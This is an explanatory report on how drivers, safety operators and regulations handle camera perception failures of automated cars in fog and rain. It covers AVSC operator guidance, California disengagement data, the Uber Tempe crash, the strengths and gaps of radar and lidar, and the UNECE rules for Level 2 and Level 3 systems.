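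The recommended speed depends on which object the designers base it on. For the pale grey lorry, which the detector finds from only 14 metres, it would be about 28 km/h. Hardly anyone would accept that on a motorway, but a speed based on the dark car would be much too high to stop for the lorry. It would be more honest to warn the driver that the car cannot be relied on to stop for pale vehicles, and to hand back control while there is still time.

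That message has to come while the road still looks fairly clear. Even for a dark car, 100 km/h is too fast once visibility falls below about 200 metres. A driver who takes 7 seconds to respond and then slows gently from 100 to 67 km/h covers about 300 metres, so the message must appear at least 300 metres before the point where visibility falls to 100 metres.

A warning 40 seconds ahead, like those that Pakdamanian and colleagues used, would have to reach a car at 100 km/h about 1.1 kilometres before the fog. The car's own cameras might provide that warning if the fog thickens gradually over a kilometre. At the sharp edge of a fog bank, the information would have to come from the driver's eyes or from outside the car. In a study by the American highway agency FHWA, people drove a test vehicle in simulated heavy rain and received messages about visibility and the road surface.

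The display should attract attention when the cameras' range changes, so that the driver does not have to keep checking it. A sound or vibration could do this, but it would annoy the driver more whenever the estimate is wrong. Tesla faced the same trade-off with its quieter alert. The reason and the recommended speed should then stay on the screen for more than 3 seconds.

The display also needs a way to show that it has no estimate. On an empty road with worn markings, the software may have nothing to judge the fog by. Leaving the last good figure on the screen would repeat the problem of Seppelt and Lee's frozen shape, and the driver could not tell an old reading from a new one. Replacing the figure with the words "camera range unknown" would be less reassuring, and in fog it would give the driver a good reason to slow down.

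## How do professional safety operators handle bad weather?

A company that pays people to supervise its test vehicles can choose who gets the job, let them practise handling failures on a closed track and tell them each morning what is wrong with the current software, none of which happens for private drivers.

### Selection and training

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary guide on safety operators, to which Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Daimler and Uber's self-driving division contributed. AVSC (2019) lists the operator's two main duties as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle when one happens. The guide covers vehicles that companies intend to make fully self-driving eventually, not Level 2 cars.

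Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violations in the past three years. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail.

In the classroom, trainees learn what each type of sensor does well and badly, so they can adjust their trust as conditions change. On a closed course, trainers then degrade the system or put it in a situation it cannot handle, and the trainee has to recognise the effect and take over. AVSC rules out such exercises on public roads but allows simulators for the riskier ones. These exercises closely resemble practice with silent failures, which private drivers never get.

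The guide therefore recommends training on sensor limits and degraded operation, but it doesn't name fog, rain or glare. Its only explicit mention of weather is the forecast, which it includes in the pre-trip briefing. A company could follow the guide closely and still train its operators only in clear weather.

SAE (2020) revised J3018, its guidance on testing prototypes on public roads, to include AVSC's material. The guidance also advises managers to explain any update that affects the vehicle's performance and to pair novices with experienced testers. SAE's public summary does not mention weather either.

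### From forecast to report

AVSC's procedures are general, but it is possible to follow them through a hypothetical test drive with fog in the forecast.

Before the drive, a manager briefs the crew on the forecast, the route, recent software changes and known limitations. If yesterday's crew found that the new version loses pale vehicles in mist, today's crew should hear about it. A private driver rarely gets such specific information about an update.

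AVSC sets no minimum visibility for testing, so the company has to set its own. A car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a wet road needs 61 metres to stop, assuming the brakes take one second to respond and then slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The illustrative detector used earlier, which needs 20% contrast, can detect a dark car at that distance if visibility is at least 113 metres. To detect the pale grey lorry, it would need visibility of about 450 metres.

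A company that set the limit at 113 metres would rely on its operator to spot the pale lorry. The operator would first see it from about 67 metres but, at that speed and with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, would need 95 metres to stop. Neither the software nor the operator could therefore be relied on to stop in time.

Next, the crew inspects the vehicle and checks that the sensors are clean, free of scratches and firmly mounted. AVSC places this check at the start of a shift, but in drizzle a lens may not stay clean for long. Preparations should restart whenever the crew, vehicle or trip changes. A company could treat the arrival of fog as such a change, although AVSC does not specifically recommend this.

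The guide has no rule for lowering the speed in fog or switching to manual control at a certain visibility. Operators learn to take over before a situation becomes unsafe, which leaves the timing to their judgement. A written rule, such as taking over whenever a fog bank comes into view, would make the decision easier, but the company would collect less data on how the software performs in fog, which its engineers may want.

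AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. This helps in fog because the second person can compare the display with the road while the operator keeps looking ahead.

The guide's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, with more frequent breaks if conditions require them. Two hours is four times the half-hour limit from the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

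After the trip, the crew reports the conditions, any unusual behaviour and every unplanned takeover. Engineers investigate, and new limitations go on the list for later shifts. For a camera problem, the most useful report would record the visibility, the object and the distance at which the software detected it, because "took over in fog" alone would be little help to the next crew.

### What the public records show

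For years, California required companies to report each disengagement, meaning each time a test vehicle left automated mode because of a failure or because the driver had to take over for safety. The old rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, required a plain description of the causes, including weather, so in principle the reports could show how often fog or rain made a professional take over.

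*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) sorts the reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause and summarises an earlier study of reports from 2014 to 2018. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) counts causes in the reports for 2019 to 2022. Both papers cover the 2022 reports.

| Reports | Disengagements analysed | Perception | Where weather appears |
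|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | About 1,200 (21%) | Within "environmental or other road user", about 690 (12%) |
| 2019–2022 | 39,273 | 3,804 (10%) | No separate count; "environment and other road users" has 6,352 (16%) |
| 2022 | 8,216 | About 1,690 (21%) | No category |
| 2023 | 6,562 | About 790 (12%) | No category |

None of these counts covers weather alone. The environmental category in the first row also includes roadworks, debris, emergency vehicles and the behaviour of other drivers. Khan and colleagues had no weather category for 2022 and 2023 because the descriptions did not clearly give weather as a cause. The lack of a category is weak evidence that weather caused no trouble, since a company might report a car's failure to detect a lorry in fog simply as a perception problem.

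The descriptions are also repetitive. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in a slightly larger set of 6,584 reports for 2023. Some follow a template that mentions the weather even when it was fine, such as "Non-inclement weather, dry roads". Ward grouped the descriptions with software that first removed common words and anything containing a hyphen or other symbol, so in Ward's example it removed "non-inclement" and kept "weather". The label of one resulting group refers to failures in adverse conditions, but some of the group's reports may describe good weather.

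The percentages also depend heavily on which companies were testing. Apple filed about 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports, so a change in how it wrote them could shift the overall percentages.

#### Why they are not failure rates

The number of miles driven per disengagement can change even when the software doesn't. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated this figure for Nuro, a self-driving company, and got 2,044 miles in 2024 but only 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have tested on harder roads or told its operators to take over sooner.

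Companies count disengagements differently. Khan and colleagues report that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out cases that would have been harmless. Other companies may include them. People started about 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some purely as a precaution, so a cautious operator can make a car's record look worse.

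Differences in weather also make companies' disengagement counts hard to compare. Suppose two companies have identical cars that average one disengagement per 1,000 miles in clear air and 20 in fog. The first company cancels its drives in fog, covers 10,000 clear miles and reports 10 disengagements. The second covers 9,000 clear miles and 1,000 foggy ones and reports 29, so its cars appear almost three times as bad. Correcting for this would take a record of the miles driven in each kind of weather, but the old rule required only monthly totals.

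California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) notes that the reports were not designed to compare companies. They also left out services that had moved from testing to deployment.

California's new rules drop disengagement reports because, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. They must also report hard braking on faster roads and driverless cars that become immobilised.

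The new definition should remove many trivial events from the data, but it may also leave out good supervision. It excludes precautionary takeovers, such as when an operator takes over at the edge of a fog bank before anything has gone wrong, while an operator who waits and then brakes hard for a lorry may appear in the data.

Neither system counts a failure that nobody noticed and that caused no harm. For example, a car might fail to detect a cyclist while the operator is looking at a phone, but the cyclist happens to turn onto another road before the car reaches them.

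### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was watching a television programme. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most detailed public account of a paid supervisor failing to watch the road.

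The crash happened at night, but the road was dry and lit and there was no rain or snow, so it is evidence about vigilance rather than weather.

The car was travelling at 45 mph when a woman began to cross the road, pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist at different times, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead.

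The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, including one glance that lasted 26.5 seconds.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. When the sensors first detected the pedestrian, she was 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and nothing blocked the operator's view. At 45 mph, a driver braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, which leaves 3.3 seconds to react. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

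Nothing in the operator's record made her an obvious risk. She had completed Uber's three-week training, which included exercises with dummy pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and had received an award for her performance. She had also completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Those trips may have taught her that little happened when she looked away, as with the commuter's hundred wet drives.

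Uber had made such a lapse harder to catch. In autumn 2017, it removed the second crew member, whose job was to log events, and gave that task to the operator. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually only did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

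When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each vehicle, monitored their attention in real time and limited the speed to 25 mph. These are sensible responses to inattention, but only the lower speed would also give an attentive operator more time in fog. In daytime fog with 50 metres of visibility, a fully attentive driver travelling at 45 mph would have about half a second to react to a dark obstacle.

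### Monitors and remote staff

As a robotaxi company gains confidence in its software, it moves the supervisor away from the controls. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. The employee could see fog as well as any driver but had no brake pedal, so ending a ride early became more important. Tesla told its first riders that bad weather might limit or suspend the service.

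Waymo's driverless cars have no one on board to monitor them, so the company has to decide for its fleet whether to keep driving in bad weather. On 25 December 2025, it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash-flood warning. The pause suggests caution, but it does not show how well the cars would have coped with the rain.

City authorities could also require companies to earn permission to drive in bad weather. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, proposed by San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), has five stages, from testing with a safety operator to a full driverless service. Each stage has its own limits on weather, hours and area, and a company must meet safety standards to reach the next.

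Remote supervisors have less guidance. SAE's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*, covers only test drivers inside the vehicle.

A remote operator can still judge some camera problems well, because a drop of water or a patch of mud usually shows up on one camera and not on its neighbour. The operator may also have information that the car lacks, such as a weather warning or the view from another of the company's vehicles two kilometres ahead, which could reveal a fog bank before the car reaches it.

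It is much harder to judge whether a grey, empty-looking road really is empty. People may need less contrast than a detector, so a remote operator could in principle spot a lorry that the software has missed. But compressing the video to send it over a data link can smooth away faint differences in brightness. If the fog has a brightness of 200 units, a lorry with 5% contrast is only 10 units darker. Someone in the car might just be able to see it, even if the remote operator sees only fog.

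The picture also arrives late. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 45 mph is already 6 metres ahead of where the operator sees it. This matters most when the operator is driving the car remotely. A remote assistant who only advises a stopped car has more time, but waiting doesn't restore the missing contrast. If the car requests confirmation that the way ahead is clear, the assistant may have to refuse and send somebody to look.

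## Could other sensors or weather limits relieve the driver?

In fog, the supervisor of a camera-based car may have to notice a failure without any warning from the car. Manufacturers could help by adding sensors that work where cameras perform poorly, or by limiting the car's speed or preventing it from driving in bad weather. Regulators could also require the car to detect the failure itself. Each of these measures helps in some conditions but has drawbacks.

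### What other sensors can detect

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Most car radars use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, roughly 400 times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Heavy rain weakens the waves and produces some false echoes, because raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength. Sunlight and darkness do not affect radar. Radar also measures directly how fast an object is approaching, whereas a camera system must calculate this from successive images.

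Radar captures little detail. The smallest angle that an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a motorway lane. Such a radar may not distinguish a stopped lorry from a sign beside the road. Many older car radars also could not measure height, so their software often ignored stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges and drain covers. As a result, it could also ignore a stopped lorry. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed.

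Lidar does the same with laser pulses and produces a far more detailed three-dimensional picture, by day or night. Its wavelength is only about a thousandth of a millimetre, though, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light, and each pulse has to cross the fog twice. The strength of the echo from a large object falls with distance roughly as:

exp(−2βd) / d²

Suppose a lidar can detect a dark car from at most 250 metres in clear air. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, it would detect that car from about 52 metres, close to the illustrative camera detector's 54. If a pale lorry reflects five times as much light, the lidar would detect it from about 70 metres and the camera from only 14. Lidar may therefore help most with the pale objects that a camera loses first. Its real range could be shorter, because fog also reflects laser light straight back into the sensor.

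Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they need no daylight, and low sun or headlights rarely dazzle them. They are particularly good at finding people and animals, whereas radar is not. They are less dependable in fog. Their wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets, so they get through fine-droplet fog better than visible light does, but lose most of that advantage when the droplets are larger. Rain makes objects harder to tell apart by cooling everything to a similar temperature, and a lorry that has stood for hours may be hard to detect because it is no warmer than the air. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, where it gets dirty.

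| Sensor | Fog | Rain | Low sun | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Range shrinks, most of all for pale objects | Drops on the glass blur the image | Can lose objects completely | Needs contrast |
| Radar | Almost unaffected | Slightly weaker | Unaffected | Pedestrians, bicycles, fine detail |
| Lidar | Range shrinks and false echoes appear | Weaker, with some false echoes | Mostly unaffected | Dark objects |
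| Thermal camera | Better than a camera in some fog, similar in other fog | Temperature differences fade | Mostly unaffected | Objects at air temperature |

Unlike a thermal camera, the short-wave infrared camera that Mehra and colleagues tested in glare records reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, so its results are weak evidence about thermal cameras.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent measurements agree with the physics on radar and disagree, at first sight, about lidar.

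*RADE-Net* (2026) compared a radar-only network with networks that used lidar, cameras or both. Systems with lidar did best in normal weather, but the radar network outperformed them in almost every category of bad weather. It detected pedestrians and bicycles poorly, partly because they return weak echoes and false signals from larger objects hid them. The training data also contained few of them, so some of this weakness might be fixable.

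All the radar systems in the paper scored notably higher in bad weather than in normal weather. Fog cannot improve a radar, so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier for another reason, such as lighter traffic. Comparing two sensors in the same weather is therefore more reliable than comparing one sensor across different weather.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested systems that combine data from several vehicles, in conditions absent from their training. Within one family of networks, combining lidar and camera worked best in clear weather and rain, but its average precision fell to 33 out of 100 in fog. A radar-camera combination that used the radar's speed measurements reached 65 in sparse scenes with fog, and the same in sparse scenes with both fog and rain. In dense scenes, combining lidar and radar worked best in another family of networks, so lidar still had some use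 there.

Lidar looks much better in *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining sensors according to their current reliability. Adding lidar to one camera-radar system raised its score in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. That system was designed for an older type of radar, so the researchers discarded their radar's height data, which probably left more for the lidar to contribute. "Bad weather" also covers several conditions, and lidar works far better in moderate rain than in dense fog.

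The same paper reports that adding a camera to lidar and radar always helped in normal weather. In bad weather, it sometimes helped and sometimes made detection worse, because the network took in corrupted images along with good ones. Weighting the sensors by reliability made the system less vulnerable to corrupted images.

None of these papers tested a production car, and none measured whether a supervisor had less to do.

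### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known carmaker to rely on cameras alone, and the case for this approach is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. People drive by sight, and road signs, markings and brake lights are all designed for human eyes. Visible light must therefore carry enough information to drive at least as well as a person in any weather a person can drive in.

Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which can send back examples of rare conditions for training. This could help in fog. If better training cut the contrast a detector needs from 20% to 5%, its range for a dark car in fog with 100 metres of visibility would grow from 54 to 100 metres. Each further halving of the required contrast would add only 23 metres.

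In August 2025, Elon Musk argued on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car can't determine which sensor is right when they conflict with the cameras. For example, if the camera and radar each missed 10% of obstacles in fog, and their misses were unrelated, they would disagree about 18% of obstacles.

- If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it misses 19%, nearly twice as many as with the camera alone.
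- If it brakes when either one does, it misses only 1%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both.

Real systems weigh the evidence instead of counting votes, but a badly designed combination can do worse than one good sensor. The result in *RAF* is an example, although there the camera was the sensor that made performance worse.

Sensors are valuable together when they fail for different reasons. Fog that hides a lorry from a camera hardly affects a radar, so their misses are close to unrelated. If each sensor missed 10% of obstacles and the misses were unrelated, 1% of obstacles would escape both. If the misses shared a cause, and the radar missed half of the obstacles that the camera missed, 5% would escape both. A camera and a lidar are closer to this shared-cause case in fog, though not in glare. A pedestrian in fog may be hard for both a camera and a radar to detect, for separate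 reasons.

Human sight is also a modest standard for a camera to meet. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a camera that saw as well as a person would leave less than a second to spare at 100 km/h on a wet road.

If the radar detects a large object 80 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, the disagreement is evidence that the camera may be degraded. Camera-only software lacks this evidence, which is one reason NHTSA's interest in Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document matters. The car can ease off the accelerator and alert the driver while it gathers more evidence about which sensor is right.

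The problem of conflicting sensors seems a good reason to combine them carefully but a weak reason to leave radar out. Extra sensors do cost money and need cleaning and calibration, and they can put a Level 2 driver in a stranger position. In fog, a car with radar might keep following a lorry when the driver, who is still responsible for avoiding a collision, can see neither the lorry nor a cyclist the radar has missed.

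### Slowing down or refusing to drive

A manufacturer can also prevent the system from operating in weather it handles badly. The first Level 3 cars on sale had such limits. In 2023, California's motor vehicle department approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot only for daylight use on certain highways at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which reached German customers in 2024, worked in the dark but only up to 60 km/h. Both makers accepted narrow operating conditions so that drivers could look away from the road.

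A rule can tie speed to detection range more finely than that. UNECE's Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, sets a minimum detection range for each top speed a manufacturer declares (clause 7.1.1).

| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
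| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The last two columns are calculated from the regulation's deceleration figure. Half a second is enough for a computer to start braking but not for a person, so the rule is written for a car that stops itself. A driver with the average takeover time would need 153 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

Clause 7.1.1 also requires the car to lower its maximum speed when its actual range or grip falls short. For the illustrative detector in fog with 100 metres of visibility, the same table would allow about 74 km/h if the vehicle ahead were a dark car. The detector's range for the pale lorry is 14 metres, which is below anything in the table, and a car that reacted in half a second would have to slow to about 35 km/h. A manufacturer would probably prefer to hand over control or fit a radar.

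This only works if the car knows its current range. The regulation gives an example of a suitable self-check, which is to confirm that the system has detected at least one object as far away as its declared range since starting (5.1.6). This resembles the driver's check on how far away oncoming cars first appear on the display. But one detection shortly after leaving home would be poor evidence of the range an hour later in fog, so clause 7.1.5 separately requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that reduce the range. The three options it lists are preventing activation, handing control back, and slowing down when visibility is too low.

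The strongest argument for weather limits is that they stop the car from entering fog too fast for its sensors, whether or not the driver has noticed anything. The drawback is that the system is unavailable when a tired commuter most wants help. A car travelling at 74 km/h in fog may also have a vehicle behind it travelling at 110 km/h.

In patchy fog, a weather limit can also force repeated handovers. On 40 kilometres of motorway with a fog patch every 5 kilometres, a system that hands over at each patch and offers to resume after it would ask the driver to take over eight times in less than half an hour. Each time, a driver who has been watching a film would have to work out what the traffic is doing just as visibility drops. The system could wait for ten clear minutes before offering to resume, but then it would hardly drive at all on that road.

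If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure (5.4.4.1). At a steady 100 km/h, it would cover 278 metres in that time. The car can slow down while it waits (5.4.3), and it must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle (5.2.4), so it should not hold its speed in thick fog as the simulated car in Li's experiment did. It may still stop in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on, where following drivers can't see it until they are close. To reduce that danger, a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach a hard shoulder.

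### Who has to notice?

Three documents divide responsibility for noticing failing camera perception between the car, the driver and the manufacturer. Two are the UNECE regulations for Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The third, ISO 21448, is a voluntary engineering standard from 2022 on dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a clean, working camera being unable to detect a lorry in fog.

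| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting limits | The car must "aim to" detect them (5.3.5.1). The manufacturer must justify any it cannot detect (5.3.5.4) | The car must recognise every situation that requires a handover (5.4.1) | Engineers must look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them (clause 7) |
| Informing the driver | At once when the car detects that it has passed a limit (5.3.5.1), and earlier if it detects one approaching (5.3.5.5) | A takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as bad weather (5.4.2.2) | No particular warning |
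| Monitoring attention | Hands and eyes (5.5.4.2.1.1) | Whether the driver is available to take over (6.1.3) | No particular monitor, but engineers must consider foreseeable misuse |

The clause numbers are those of the original Regulation 171 and the 2023 version of Regulation 157.

In the Level 2 column, both duties to inform depend on detection. If the software doesn't recognise the fog, it can't report it, so the car can comply with UNECE's rule without informing the driver. The manufacturer must describe what happens when a system stays active beyond its limits and how the car is kept safe (5.3.5.2.2). It must also explain the system's limitations to customers in language a non-technical reader can understand (5.6), although the regulation states that nobody can guarantee they will read it.

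The attention rules set time limits that are long for driving in fog. A Level 2 car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for 5 seconds, in which the car travels 139 metres at 100 km/h. If the driver ignores every warning, the car may take up to 18 seconds, or 500 metres at that speed, to begin its own emergency response. Manufacturers could use shorter limits whenever the wipers or fog lamps are on, but the clauses that set these maximums do not require it.

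Level 3 drivers may look away, so the monitor instead checks that they are available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it must warn the driver at once, then issue a takeover request if the driver hasn't responded after 15 seconds (6.1.3.1). A driver could therefore fall asleep about 45 seconds before the car requested a takeover, which is tolerable only if the car can drive safely without help in the meantime.

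Regulation 157 does not require radar or lidar, but under clause 7.1.8 a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not cause a hazardous event. A camera that misses a lorry in fog while working normally fits that description, and a second type of sensor, such as radar or lidar, is an obvious way to meet the requirement.

ISO 21448 applies earlier, during design. Engineers would list fog as a triggering condition and the camera's need for contrast as a weakness, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers misuse, which Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025) describe in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend. They follow an example method from Annex B of the standard, which traces misuse to causes such as false recognition and misjudgement. A driver who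 thinks fog affects only human eyes would be an example of false recognition, and one who expects the car to brake for a hidden lorry would be an example of misjudgement.

Annex B is guidance, not a requirement. Patel and colleagues' scenario involved missing lane markings in clear daylight, with a takeover request. They had not yet evaluated how well their approach reduces misuse. A manufacturer could apply the same method to a silent failure in fog, but under the standard, engineers have to think of that scenario themselves.

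#### Changes in 2026

In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft 02 series of amendments to Regulation 171, which sets rules for Level 2 systems, and sent it for a vote in June. According to *UN R171* (2026), a page from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the draft improves the driver-monitoring requirements but also extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's warned that the extensions might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and does not repair safety deficiencies in the last.

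Separate proposals from April would clarify how a system detects its limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of them, for the 01 series, would also let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A May proposal would amend the original text's clause on detecting limits, 5.3.5.1, and was still under review when GlobalAutoRegs listed it.

Regulation 157 has changed less. In June 2025, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a supplement that, according to the GlobalAutoRegs (2025) summary, deals with lane changes and the system's status after starting. The summary does not mention weather.

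On 24 June 2026, the forum made a larger change by adopting the first global rules for automated driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the rules cover Level 3 and above and require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must show this with simulation, track tests and real driving. A competent and careful driver slows down in fog, so the benchmark should rule out a car that doesn't. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules should take effect in January 2027 and do not cover assisted systems, so they do not help Level 2 drivers.

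### Can the car know, and can the driver cover for it?

The Level 3 rule relies on a system being able to recognise its own limits, whereas the Level 2 rule allows for systems that sometimes can't. To stay within its limits, a system needs to estimate how far away it could currently detect a lorry, and drive no faster than that distance allows. It doesn't need to report a lorry it has not detected, which sceptics point out is impossible. Extra sensors make the estimate easier, even on an empty road. For example, fog reflects a lidar's laser light back into the sensor, which makes objects harder to find but also provides a measurement of the fog. It is still difficult to handle conditions that no engineer anticipated, and to choose a single safe speed when the detection range differs greatly between a dark car and a pale one.

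Defenders of the Level 2 approach reply that a system does not have to detect every problem if an attentive person is watching. They can point to drivers who stepped in when their car had stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, and to emergency braking, which Regulation 171 also requires. Critics cite the takeover experiments, in which some people looked straight at an obstacle and still waited for the car to brake.

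Fog gives the critics a further argument because the driver's eyes, like the camera, depend on visible light and contrast. A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the system it backs up, so inside fog, radar is a more independent check on the camera than the driver is. In daylight, though, the driver can see a fog bank from 300 metres away and slow down before entering it. Radar cannot provide this early warning because it barely detects fog.
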